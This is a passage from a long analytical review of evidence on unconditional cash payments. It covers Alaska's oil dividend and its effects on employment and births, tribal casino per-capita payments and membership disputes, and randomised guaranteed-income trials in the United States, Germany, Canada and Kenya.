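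To test whether such differences could arise by chance, Jones and Marinescu repeated the calculation 1,836 times, each time pretending that a dividend had begun in a particular state and year between 1978 and 2013. About 94 per cent of these imaginary dividends had a larger apparent effect on employment than the real one, but only 2 per cent had a larger apparent effect on part-time work. The 2 per cent figure makes the part-time result look more certain than it is, because many of the comparisons overlap. An imaginary dividend in Ohio in 1990, for example, uses almost the same data as one in 1991. Using only the 51 comparisons that start in 1982 gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In *A Replication of Jones & Marinescu (2022)*, Bacher, Herrera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect on part-time work when they matched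 states on more characteristics, though they accept Jones and Marinescu's main conclusion.

### Why employment may not have fallen

Jones and Marinescu calculate that the dividend should have lowered Alaska's employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points if Alaskans had responded like Swedish lottery winners. They suggest this didn't happen because recipients spent their dividends locally, so local businesses needed more workers. A single lottery winner spends too little to have this effect. They estimate from other research on local spending that the dividend spending would add about one percentage point to the employment rate.

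If this is right, employment should have held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell mainly outside Alaska, such as mines. Jones and Marinescu found this pattern, but they call the evidence only suggestive. The confidence interval for employment includes a fall of 1.7 percentage points. The results therefore rule out a collapse in employment, but they don't show that Alaskans responded differently from lottery winners.

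Studies that don't use a synthetic Alaska give different estimates of how much the dividend reduces work. *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*, a review, describes one study of 2005 to 2015 in which men worked 182 fewer hours a year because of the dividend, and married women 151 fewer. These reductions seem too large, because a couple who cut back that much at $15 an hour would lose about $5,000 in pay, while Jones and Marinescu put the average family's dividends at about $3,900. Another study in the review, of the months around the payment, found a net fall in work of only 0.2 per cent over the year.

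Harstad (2017), in *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters*, reports a telephone survey of 1,004 voters. Jones and Marinescu cite its finding that 55 per cent saw no effect of the dividend on people's willingness to work, while 21 per cent saw a positive effect and 16 per cent a negative one. The payment is small, so the majority view that it has no effect is unsurprising.

### More births, or earlier ones

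Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly (2024) compared Alaska with a synthetic Alaska and estimated that the dividend raised fertility by about 13 per cent between 1982 and 1988 (cited in Luo and Zhou, 2026, *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation*). The increase was mainly among women over 20. Teenage births and abortions did not change significantly, which suggests that the extra births were mostly planned.

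Cowan and Wyndham Douds, in *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility*, used year-to-year changes in the dividend's size and found that fertility was higher one and two years after larger payments. Two average payments in a row, rather than two of the smallest, would raise births from 80.0 to 86.5 a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, an increase of 8 per cent. The effect was largest for first births, and the payments again had no effect on abortions. Wyndham Douds says in Basic Income Today's *Can a universal basic income solve America's baby bust?* that births rose most among unmarried people, people who had not finished high school and Alaska Natives. The dividend therefore probably did not raise births mainly by encouraging marriage, whereas marriage explained part of the rise among Swedish lottery winners.

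The study comparing Alaska with other states includes any effect of knowing that the payments will continue, but it also includes the effects of anything else that changed in Alaska after 1982. The study comparing years within Alaska avoids much of this problem, since the size of each year's payment depended mainly on the fund's investments rather than on the local economy. But it shows only how people respond to an unusually large or small payment.

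Neither design can show whether women had more children in total or only had them earlier. Suppose that 100 women in a town turn 26 every year, and that each has her only child at 27. A new payment then leads them all to have the child at 26 instead. Each woman still has one child, but the town has 200 births in the first year, because two age groups have their babies at once, before returning to 100 a year.

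Luo and Zhou tried to separate these effects with survey data from 1976 to 2025. For women of each age and generation, they compared births in Alaska with births in the rest of the country, relative to the difference before the dividend. They then split each estimated effect into two parts:

effect = generation effect + age effect.

The age effects add up to zero, so they capture only earlier or later births. The generation effect captures changes in completed fertility.

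Much of the increase came from women having children earlier. Births rose most among women in their early twenties, and the effect was negative for women in their thirties. Early generations also had about 0.1 more children per woman over their lifetimes, with the largest increase among women born in the late 1960s. The effect was close to zero for women born since the 1980s, but this is partly a projection because many of them are still of childbearing age.

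An extra 0.1 children per woman is ten per 100 women, a large increase for such a small payment. In the pooled lottery results, $100,000 added about one child per 100 winners within five years. Jones and Marinescu estimate that a lifetime of dividends is worth about $119,000 to an average family, which is similar to the lottery sum. The longer period may explain part of the difference.

The dividend also rewards having children, because each child gets one, whereas a lottery prize stays the same however many children the winner has. The 18 payments from 2007 to 2024 totalled nearly $27,000 per person. The Alaskan results are evidence that a universal payment can raise births, at least for a time, but they don't show that an equal payment to adults alone would. If the results are right, money can encourage people to have children even when it doesn't make them richer than their neighbours.

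### How much one state can show

Alaska changed in many other ways when the dividend began. In 1981 the state's oil revenue was $13,632 per adult, more than 13 times the first dividend of $1,000. The state also stopped taxing personal incomes around this time. Its population grew by 19 per cent between 1982 and 1986, then fell for two years. Some women who gave birth in Alaska in 1986 had not lived there in 1981, and people who move to a booming state may be more likely than others to start a family.

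A synthetic Alaska can account for these changes only if the states in it went through similar ones. Wyoming has oil, but no other state is likely to have had a boom this large for its population. Jones and Marinescu also tried matching states on oil production, but they had only five years of data from before the dividend, and those years came after the construction of the Trans-Alaska pipeline.

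Another problem is that Luo and Zhou's method attributes to the dividend any change since 1976–81 in the difference between Alaska and other states. American women have been having children later for decades. If Alaskans delayed less for reasons unrelated to the dividend, the difference would still appear as an effect of the dividend on timing. Luo and Zhou got similar results with a synthetic Alaska, but that comparison also depends on a few unusual years before 1982.

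The estimates of the effect on births from year to year are therefore more convincing than those of completed fertility. A comparison with a single state can rule out very large effects on work, but it can't reliably detect a change of one or two percentage points.

### A right of residents

The first plan for the dividend would have ranked Alaskans by how long they had lived there. In 1980 the legislature decided to pay each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. A one-year resident would get $50, and someone who had been there since 1959 would get $1,050. Kuwait ranks its citizens similarly, by whether their families had settled there before 1920.

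Residents who had arrived in 1978 sued, and in June 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the plan by eight votes to one. Alaska had argued that long-standing residents deserved a reward for their past contributions, but the court held that this was not a legitimate purpose. It warned that a state that could vary dividends by length of residence might do the same with university fees or government jobs, and that such reasoning would let states divide citizens into "expanding numbers of permanent classes". Some Alaskans had also objected. A state legislator called Randolph said in the debate that newcomers had built the oil pipeline and were tired of others penalising them for not having been born in Alaska. The state paid everyone $1,000 that year.

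The 1980 law described oil and other natural resources as "belonging to them as Alaskans", and many residents seem to see the dividend as theirs in the same way. *The Social Meaning of Basic Income* (2026), a conference paper based on interviews with 40 Alaskans, argues that people accept the payment because they see it as part of an exchange. There is little sign of stigma in receiving it, perhaps because it goes to nearly everyone and so does not mark anyone as poor. Welfare and some cash trials, by contrast, single out people with low incomes.

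Not receiving the dividend may indicate more about a person's standing than receiving it does. *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend and Membership in the State's Political Community* argues that court rulings on eligibility partly show who "counts" as a full member of the state. Since September 2026, people whose convictions a court has overturned have been able to ask for dividends they missed.

Alaskans have become more attached to the dividend. The Omidyar Network reports that 64 per cent of respondents in Harstad's survey said they would rather raise state income taxes than end the dividend to pay for government services, up from 29 per cent in 1984. The survey was commissioned by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed incomes. Voters might also answer differently if they had to pay the tax.

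The legislature has set the dividend in budget negotiations since 2017 (Petersburg Pilot, *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3*, 2024), and it competes with schools and other services for the same money. In 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900 and lawmakers chose $1,000, the smallest dividend ever after adjusting for inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). The old formula would have paid about $3,800 (Bohrer, *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*, 2025). The $200 added in 2026 came from higher oil revenue during the US war with Iran.

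In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, Keithley (2026) argues that cutting the dividend to fund the government is hardest on families with low and middle incomes. This is true as a share of income, since losing $2,800 takes 10% of a $28,000 income and only 1% of a $280,000 income. However, poorer families may also depend more on the services that the money pays for. A columnist who had supported the dividend for decades concluded in *Is Alaska's dividend a good model for the world?* (Anchorage Daily News, 2018) that it had changed Alaska for the worse. Alaskans expect a dividend every year, but they can't know how much it will be.

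Almost no study has directly measured the dividend's effect on status. Saport's *New ISER report* summarises a 2019 review of research on the dividend's effects on employment, spending, health, poverty, inequality and crime. None of these outcomes shows whether Alaskans now judge each other less by their jobs. A payment of $1,200 gives them little reason to, since most still need a wage. Some American tribes pay much more, but only to people who can prove they are members.

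## American tribes that share casino profits

Some American Indian tribes pay each member a share of the profits from tribe-owned casinos. These per-capita payments resemble Alaska's dividend, except that people qualify by belonging to the tribe rather than by living in the state. Most tribes pay little or nothing. A few have paid enough to live on, which makes membership very valuable and gives members a reason to argue about who belongs.

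### Who gets paid, and how much

Tribal casinos spread after a Supreme Court ruling in 1987 and the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988. The act lets tribes spend casino profits on their governments, members' welfare, economic development, charity and local services. To pay members individually, a tribe also needs federal approval of its plan for dividing the money, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs.

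The United States recognises more than 570 tribes. In one database, 129 of them have at some point paid members a share of casino revenue (Crepelle, Mahdavi and Parker, *Effects of per capita payments on governance*, 2022). These payments are often about $1,000 a year, though some exceed $100,000 (Crepelle, *The Tribal per Capita Payment Conundrum*, 2020). In 2007 the Oneida Nation of Wisconsin approved a single payment of $5,000 to members under 62 and $10,000 to those 62 and older (*BIA approves Oneida Nation $88M per capita*, 2007).

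The largest tribes have mostly chosen not to make payments to their members. The Navajo Nation rejected the idea in 1965, long before it had casinos, partly because each share would have been small. Casinos have not made most Native people rich. *The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act and Its Effects on American Indian Economic Development* (Akee, Spilde and Taylor, 2015) reports that the average income of Indians on reservations rose from $7,673 a year in 1990 to $11,406 in 2006–10, after adjusting for inflation. The average for all Americans in 2006–10 was $26,893.

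### Cherokee children before and after the casino

The best evidence on these payments comes from a study that happened to be under way when one tribe began making them. In 1993 the epidemiologist Jane Costello and colleagues began the Great Smoky Mountains Study, which followed the mental health of 1,420 children in western North Carolina. About 350 of them belonged to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. After the researchers had interviewed the families for several years, the tribe opened a casino and began paying every member twice a year. The Cherokee children's non-Native neighbours got no payments, so they could serve as a comparison group.

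Payments averaged about $5,000 per person a year in the longer run, but the tribe held children's shares in trust until they grew up. *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the money at first raised household incomes by about $3,500 a year, or 15 per cent. This was far too little to live on, but it closed about a quarter of the $13,000 income gap between Cherokee households and their neighbours.

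The children were 9, 11 or 13 when the study began. The two younger groups lived in homes that received payments by the time they were 15 or 16, while the oldest group had turned 17 when the money arrived. For one estimate, Akee and colleagues used the same method as the study of Emirati schools. They took the difference between the younger and oldest Cherokee groups at those ages and subtracted the same difference among the neighbours. Their preferred calculation also used each group's results from before the casino opened.

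On that calculation, the payments reduced symptoms of behavioural disorders by 0.23 standard deviations and symptoms of emotional disorders by 0.37. Children's conscientiousness also rose by 0.21 standard deviations and their agreeableness by 0.27. The children who started with the most problems improved most. But neuroticism, a tendency towards distress, rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in emotional symptoms.

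Another reason the emotional result is less certain than the behavioural one is that Costello's first analysis, in 2003, found no change in anxiety or depression among children whose families the payments had lifted out of poverty, though it did find fewer conduct problems (*Do natural experiments have an important future in the study of mental disorders?*). Symptoms stayed high among Cherokee children whose families remained poor (*Annual Research Review*).

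Akee and colleagues also cite earlier findings from the same study that the money reduced crime and increased schooling, with strong effects in the poorest households. Their own figures imply that the younger Cherokee groups had about half a year more education at 25 than the oldest group, though the payments may not explain all of the difference.

Parents were no more or less likely to work, to work full-time or to be married after the payments began. The survey did not record their earnings separately, so it could have missed a modest cut in hours. Parents did argue less with their children, supervise them more closely and become less likely to report a poor relationship with each other. The money may have relieved strain without giving parents more free time.

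*Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,266 of the participants to age 25 or 30. The table compares the Cherokee participants with their neighbours after adjusting for childhood poverty, family instability and earlier symptoms. A ratio of 0.5 means half as many problems.

| Problems at age 25 or 30 | Ratio, Cherokee to neighbours | 95% confidence interval |
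|---|---|---|
| Anxiety symptoms | 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Cannabis symptoms | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| Alcohol symptoms | 0.97 | 0.52 to 1.81 |
| Physical health | 0.66 | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| Money and employment | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Risky or illegal behaviour | 0.57 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Social relationships | 1.04 | 0.88 to 1.21 |

These differences are surprisingly large for the amount of money, and the payments may not explain all of them. The casino also brought jobs, and the tribe spent half of its casino proceeds on the community. Copeland and colleagues reply that people did better if their families had received more money for more years of their childhood. But every neighbour scores zero on their measure, so any other lasting difference between the Cherokee and their neighbours would also look like an effect of more money. Akee and colleagues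 avoided this problem by comparing Cherokee teenagers only with each other. The effects were in the same direction and at least as large, so the payments probably did some good.

The benefits may have reached the next generation. Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program*, studied the test scores of children aged about eight or nine whose mothers had grown up in the area. For every ten childhood years a Cherokee mother had lived with the payments, her child scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.28 higher in reading than the trend among neighbours' children predicted. Both groups' scores fell, but the Cherokee children's fell less.

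Bruckner and colleagues think mothers' longer education and later childbearing explain part of the gain. Education seems the more likely explanation, because a mother's age when she gave birth had no clear link with her child's scores. The study does not show whether the payments changed how many children women had.

### A million dollars a year at Shakopee

The Shakopee Mdewakanton Sioux Community, which owns the Mystic Lake casino near Minneapolis, is an extreme case. In 2012 it had 480 members, and each adult received about $84,000 a month, or $1 million a year. The figure comes from *$1 Million Each Year for All, as Long as Tribe's Luck Holds* (Williams, 2012), a New York Times report that relied on court records and one member's confirmation. MinnPost's *Before, we were invisible* (2017) traces it to a 2004 divorce case. The tribe keeps its finances private, so outsiders learn about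 its members' lives mostly from journalists, court records and the tribe's own statements.

Within a generation, members went from poverty to great wealth. Williams reports that they had once lived in battered trailers and melted snow for bath water when the wells froze, and that three-quarters of them had received government food. In 2017 MinnPost described sprawling houses with luxury cars, boats and enormous motorhomes outside. These are familiar status markers, but they were hidden behind hills and "no trespassing" signs. The people most likely to see them were other members, who already knew how much the owner received.

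Stanley Crooks, the tribe's chairman, told the New York Times that the tribe had 99.2 per cent unemployment and that this was "entirely voluntary" (TheBlaze's *Every member of a Minnesota Indian tribe makes at least 1 million*, 2012). If Crooks meant all 480 members, about four had jobs. It is unclear whether the figure included children, or whether posts in the tribe's government, such as Crooks's own, counted as jobs.

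Even as a rough estimate, it suggests that a far smaller share of people kept working at Shakopee than among the biggest lottery winners in Massachusetts, a third of whom still had earnings after six years. The Shakopee payments were several times larger, which may fully explain the difference. But a lottery winner who quits also leaves friends behind at work, while a Shakopee member's relatives have the same income and free time. Because almost nobody in the community works, not working would hardly lower a member's status.

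The tribe is also a major donor. In one year it gave away $40 million, including $10 million for a university football stadium and grants to 19 other tribes (MPR News' *Shakopee Mdewakanton donate $40 million*, 2009). That was roughly equal to one month's payments to all its members. By 2023 its donations had passed $370 million, and it had lent other tribes about $500 million (MinnPost's *When it comes to American Indian gaming*, 2023). Crooks described the giving as a return to a tradition between tribes that poverty had interrupted.

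Gifts on this scale probably earn the tribe respect from other tribes and from politicians. They have less effect on members' status relative to each other, because the tribe gives the money collectively. The Star Tribune also describes clinics, a health insurance scheme and two water treatment plants, and governing these must give some members a public role. Little is known about how the other members spend their days or how the payments affect their families, since one divorce case can't show how often members marry, separate or have children.

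### Blood, descent and marriage

Tribes set their own membership rules, and many require a minimum blood quantum, the fraction of a person's ancestry that comes from the tribe. A child's fraction is the average of the parents' fractions. If a tribe requires one quarter and a member with one half marries an outsider, their children have one quarter and qualify. If those children also marry outsiders, the grandchildren have one eighth and do not qualify.

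Other tribes, such as the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma, require only an ancestor, however distant, on an old membership list. The Eastern Band requires an ancestor on its 1924 roll and a blood quantum of at least one sixteenth.

Under a blood-quantum rule, a member's choice of spouse can decide whether their descendants belong to the tribe. Similarly, in the aristocratic equilibrium of Cole and colleagues' model, a family that marries out loses its rank, but a tribal family may also lose a yearly payment. Large payments therefore give members a reason to marry each other, though a tiny tribe has few unrelated members to choose from. Testing whether this happens would require records of members' marriages before and after the payments began.

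### Expelling members

More than 80 tribes have recently banned or disenrolled members, or refused membership to people who qualified, according to a study by Anna Malinovskaya described in Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship Shows Tribes with Gaming Operations are 30% More Likely to Disenroll Members* (2021). As in Kuwait, people who lose their membership can lose a legal identity and an income at the same time.

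Ben Hinmon, whom the Saginaw Chippewa of Michigan disenrolled, thought it was obvious that "disenrollment is about the money" (Galanda Broadman's *Tribal Per Capitas, Disenrollment & Academia*, 2014). This is plausible because expelling members leaves more money for each of the rest. If 1,000 members share $10 million, each gets $10,000. If profits fall to $9 million, expelling 100 people restores everyone else's payment to $10,000.

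The timing of some membership disputes is consistent with a link to casino income. Saginaw Chippewa membership grew while yearly payments rose to a peak of $100,000, and disputes over hundreds of people's membership followed a fall in profits, according to *When a Citizens' Dividend Sets Off Citizenship Disputes*. The Grand Ronde of Oregon grew from about 3,400 members to more than 5,000 after opening a casino, and tightened its membership rules twice. Its payments fell from about $5,000 to just over $3,000, and the growth in membership alone could explain most of the drop. Tulalip News' *Tribal Membership Revocations* names three more tribes, the Pala, Chukchansi and Nooksack, that apparently began expelling members shortly after their casinos' cash flow fell.

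Critics may have chosen these cases because they fit their argument, so Malinovskaya's broader comparison is more useful. Tribes with casinos might differ from others in many ways, including how well their members get on. Malinovskaya therefore used geography, such as a reservation's distance from a city or main road, to predict which tribes would have casinos. Location should affect membership disputes only through its effect on a casino's profits. The study found that having a casino made disenrolment considerably more likely.

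This still does not show that members expel each other to get bigger payments. Malinovskaya could not find a similar way to isolate the effect of the payments, and the method was statistically weak in the full sample of 327 tribes. A casino also brings jobs, contracts and political power, which rival families might fight over even if the tribe paid members nothing. Being near a city could also cause disputes in other ways, such as by leading more members to marry outsiders.

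Tribes accused of expelling people for money generally deny it. They can point out that deciding who belongs is a basic part of self-government, and that leaving ineligible people on the roll is unfair to everyone else. Plenty of doubts about eligibility are real, because federal officials compiled many of the old rolls and made mistakes. Payments also don't always lead to expulsions. Even if every tribe in Malinovskaya's count had paid its members, around 40 or more of the 129 paying tribes would have had no dispute over expulsions.

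Money probably makes these disputes more common and more bitter, but it isn't their only cause. A family feud or doubts about someone's ancestry can start one, and a large payment gives people outside the quarrel a reason to care how it ends. According to a commentary in ICT, a Native news outlet, payments have turned families against each other over memberships that nobody used to question.

People expelled from a tribe can also lose their place in society. A Las Vegas reporter met Darla Hatcher, 52, who was sleeping outside an upholstery shop near her former tribe's land. According to the Native Nations Institute's *Tribal Per Capita Poverty*, she introduced herself by pointing to the land and saying, "I am a disenrolled Paiute."

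### Work, welfare and tradition

Some of the sharpest criticism of the payments comes from Native leaders. Crepelle quotes Lance Morgan, who runs the Ho-Chunk tribal company in Nebraska, calling them a "new form of welfare". Ernie Stevens Jr., chairman of the National Indian Gaming Association, said they destroy a tribe's economy and budget. Crepelle adds that hard work is a traditional indigenous value, and that people who expect money for being enrolled may lose that value. Alaskans seem much less ashamed of their dividend. One reason may be that tribes have spent generations trying to escape dependence on the federal government, so another government cheque means something different to them.

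These are the views of officials, executives and a legal scholar, and there is much less record of what members who welcome the money think. Most payments are also too small to replace a job. The Cherokee results show no sign that a few thousand dollars stops parents from working, while the evidence from Shakopee suggests that a million dollars does. Little is known about the effects of payments between those amounts.

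Critics also worry about what the money could have paid for instead. The Native Nations Institute cites research by the lawyer Greg Guedel showing that casino tribes in the Pacific Northwest reduced poverty more between 2000 and 2010 if they did not make per-capita payments. The research covered few tribes, and those that chose not to make payments may already have been better run. Defenders argue that equal payments leave officials with less money to hand out as favours and give every member a stake in the tribe's business.

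That stake affects what members want from their leaders. Crepelle and colleagues report that during the Covid pandemic, casinos closed for an average of 90 days if their tribes made payments to members and 120 days if they didn't. The gap remained after they adjusted for casino size and location. They think members who depended on the payments pressed their governments to reopen despite the health risk. The Ho-Chunk Nation of Wisconsin had to stop its payments when its casinos shut, and its president came under intense pressure.

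Crepelle would rather tribes use the money to reward constructive behaviour than pay people simply for being members. Members would then have to earn it, though not necessarily through a job.

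## Cash trials in rich and poor countries

Members of tribes with casinos differ from their neighbours in more than income, so it is hard to isolate the effects of their payments. Cash trials largely avoid this problem because researchers choose at random which volunteers receive money, then compare them with the rest. But most trials pay too little to live on and stop after a few years, and the recipients usually live among people who get nothing.

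### A thousand dollars a month

From November 2020 to October 2023, two American non-profit organisations paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month in the OpenResearch study. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compares them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The small payment probably encouraged the comparison group to keep answering surveys, and 96 per cent of participants responded to the last one.

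Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in northern Illinois or north-central Texas. Their households averaged three people and an income of about $29,900 a year. The larger payment raised that income by about 40 per cent, but few participants could have lived on the payment alone.

In the 2025 revision of the study, recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. This drop is close to the estimate for Swedish couples who won a lottery and well below the 52 cents for American winners, although the lottery figures depend on assumptions about how slowly people spend a prize.

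The researchers asked recipients to keep a time diary on a phone app for one random weekday and one random weekend day each month. Most of the extra time went to leisure, and some to travel other than commuting. Recipients did not spend more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even small increases. They became more interested in starting businesses, but there was no clear increase in the number who did. They also did not find better jobs, though a common argument for such payments is that they let people wait for a better job.

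Recipients' wellbeing improved in the first year, but by the second it was no longer clearly higher than the comparison group's. Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied with their lives many years later. A large prize can make someone permanently richer, whereas the cash recipients spent nearly all the money as it arrived.

The payments had no clear effect on marriage, divorce or births, but they totaled only $36,000. Going by the pooled lottery results, that sum would raise the share of single people who were married five years later by about 0.4 percentage points, too little for a trial of 3,000 people to detect.

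### Germans who kept their hours

In Germany, 122 people received 1,200 euros a month from June 2021 to May 2024. About 140,000 private donors paid for the trial, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. The recipients were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, the television station KVIA reports. They already took home 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month, so the payment equalled between about half and all of their existing income. Almost 1,700 people took part in total, according to the Frankfurt School, one of the institutions involved.

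*Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people had jobs or how often they changed them. It found a small increase in training and education, and a small but statistically insignificant shift towards part-time work. A 2026 version by Bernhard and colleagues has the same findings. Recipients typically worked about 40 hours a week, much like the comparison group, according to The Brussels Times' *Those receiving basic income do not work less*.

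The German recipients also showed large gains in mental health and in their sense of control over their lives, according to *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025). They saved more and gave nearly 8 per cent of the money to charity, family and friends. It is unclear why their wellbeing improved so much more than in the American trial. All the Germans had incomes of their own and nobody else at home to support, so the money may have given them more security.

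The trials' results on working hours differ less than they appear to. If participants' weekly hours had a standard deviation of 10, the German trial's estimate, based on 122 recipients, would have a margin of error of nearly two hours either way, so the trial could easily have missed a fall of 1.4 hours. Bernhard and colleagues also calculate that the shift to part-time work would cost the government about 7.5 per cent of the transfer in lost revenue, or 90 euros a month per recipient. If the state collects about half of each extra euro of pay, recipients earned roughly 180 euros a month less, or 15 cents per euro received, which is close to the fall of 16 cents per dollar in American recipients' own incomes.

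There may still be a real difference. The Germans were already working, whereas only 58 per cent of the Americans had jobs at the start, and the payments made it easier for people without a job to keep looking. Recipients' average spell out of work was 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's. On the other hand, the American recipients who cut back most were those without children at home, a group that includes people who live alone. The German payment was also larger relative to income, which should have reduced work more.

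### More trials, more noise

American cities and charities have run many smaller trials. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count 122 that began between 2017 and 2025. Of these, 30 chose recipients at random and have published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points, but the estimates range from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20.

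Most of this variation is probably chance. Half of the 30 trials had no more than 151 recipients. In a trial with 150 recipients and a comparison group of 175, where half of all participants have jobs, the two groups' employment rates would differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time even if the money had no effect. In the average trial, 37 per cent of participants also stopped responding, which could bias the results in either direction. People who have found work may be more willing to answer a survey about how they are doing, or may be too busy.

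Four trials were much larger than the others.

| Trial | Recipients | Typical monthly payment | Duration | Effect on share with jobs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | $1,000 | 1 year | −4 |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | $400 | 9 months | +0.2 |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | $1,000 | 3 years | −3.9 |
| Compton, California | 695 | $450 | 2 years | −5 |

These four average a fall of 3.2 points, while the other 26 average a rise of about 1.4. The large trials deserve more weight, though the Los Angeles trial lost track of 55 per cent of its participants.

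The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes the opposite, that cash strengthens employment. It draws on more than 40 trials, including some without random selection, and on participants' own accounts. Both reviews come from organisations with a stake in the argument, although the difference between large and small trials does not depend on anyone's politics. The Economic Security Project funded some of the early trials, and Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets.

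### Recipients who thought more of work

The American recipients worked a little less but came to value work slightly more. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports a 2 per cent rise in an index of how important people thought work was. Recipients were also more likely to support work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The abstract of *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports only "some evidence" of the effect.

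Interviews suggest one way it could have happened. When the trial began, a recipient called Kenzie lived with her parents, her husband and their four children, and earned money by painting murals and customising tennis shoes. She felt "like a little bit of a failure" and wanted a more prestigious job. She used some of the money to qualify in insurance and had a formal job by the end. Kenzie credited this partly to her own hard work and said her ex-husband would have done nothing good with the money. Other recipients also distinguished themselves from people who would waste it, much as applicants for Emirati citizenship distanced themselves from newer migrants.

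Some recipients may have been reluctant to admit that they were not working. Employment among recipients fell by 6.6 percentage points according to employers' reports to state agencies, but by only 2.2 points according to the recipients' own survey answers. The employers' reports leave out informal work and self-employment, but there was little sign that recipients had moved into either. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that people who had come to value work more, and to think worse of those who did not work, may have understated how much they had cut back.

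Recipients were also 4.3 percentage points more likely to report a disability. The money may have helped them see a doctor and get a diagnosis, but Vivalt and colleagues also consider that people out of work may have found it less shameful to think of themselves as disabled. The difference had faded by the final survey. Even with $1,000 a month, recipients still seem to have believed that a respectable adult has a job, though none of this is direct evidence of how other people treated them.

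### A town where everybody could enrol

From 1975 to 1977, the Mincome experiment offered a guaranteed income to every household in the town of Dauphin, Manitoba, Canada. About a fifth signed up, since the guarantee was of little use to people with good incomes.

In *More Normal than Welfare*, Calnitsky (2016) studied what Mincome participants wrote about the scheme at the time. They treated the payments as a practical matter but judged welfare in moral terms. Even people who strongly disliked government assistance felt they could take the money without contradicting themselves. Calnitsky concludes that Mincome carried no social stigma, partly because a scheme open to everyone blurs the line between the "deserving" and "undeserving" poor.

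The lack of stigma may have other explanations. Unlike welfare recipients, participants did not have to prove that they needed the money or justify how they spent it. The Canadian Museum for Human Rights' *Manitoba's Mincome experiment* attributes the lack of stigma largely to the scheme's presentation as a social experiment. Participants had a long interview, filled in a survey every three months and reported their income every month, so they may have felt that they were giving something in return. People who would have felt most ashamed may never have signed up.

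Mincome also enrolled people scattered across other Manitoba towns, where most of their neighbours could not join. *Basic Income in a Small Town* (Calnitsky and Latner, 2017) uses them as a comparison for Dauphin. SPON's *Can giving everyone free money reduce the stigma of a guaranteed income*, a reposted article, reports that labour-force participation fell by 11.3 percentage points among enrolled Dauphin households. The fall was somewhat larger than among the scattered participants. Calnitsky and Latner call the difference a "community effect" and suggest that people felt freer to stop working when everyone around them could take the money too.

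If they are right, trials that pay scattered individuals underestimate how much people would cut back on work under a universal payment. But Dauphin is one small town, and its local economy may have differed from the others'. If the four-fifths of households that didn't enrol carried on as before, participation across the town fell by only about two percentage points.

### When the neighbours get the money

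In Kenya, even a single payment could change a person's standing. Haushofer, Shapiro and Thomas describe Caren, a young woman who received $1,500 from the charity GiveDirectly in 2011. She and her husband moved out of his mother's thatched house, as was customary for an eldest son, and into one with a tin roof. Caren also began working outside the home. Her mother-in-law, who had insulted her almost daily, came to respect her more.

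A payment that raises one household's status may lower that of others. Haushofer and Shapiro (2013), in *Household Response to Income Changes*, randomly chose villages and then randomly chose poor households within them to receive at least $404. Some of the households that received nothing had neighbours who were paid, while others lived in villages where nobody was. Any difference between these two groups should be an effect of the neighbours' payments.

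In a paper first released in 2015, Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro found that people became less satisfied with their lives when their neighbours received money. In a 2019 version, the neighbours' loss of wellbeing was about half as large as the recipients' gain, and it came entirely from lower life satisfaction. An earlier trial had produced similar results, according to the World Bank's *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing*.

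A later, much larger trial in Kenya is more reassuring. Haushofer and another team gave money to all the eligible poor households in each chosen village and found no harm to people who got nothing, as Haushofer explains in an interview with Nesterak, *What Happens to People and Businesses When Cash Transfers Scale*.

*Spillover Effects of Transfer Programs* (Baseler, Gazeaud and Snowberg, 2026) combines evidence from many experiments and may explain the difference. Households that lost a cash-transfer lottery within their own village suffered psychologically in the longer term, especially the poorest ones, though their consumption and assets hardly changed. There was no such harm when an eligibility rule decided who got the money.

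People may therefore mind arbitrary treatment more than they mind a neighbour becoming richer. But loss of rank could also explain the results, because the experiments don't separate it from unfairness. Households that are too well off to qualify often remain richer than the recipients, so they may keep their rank, whereas a household that loses a lottery falls behind a neighbour who was equally poor.

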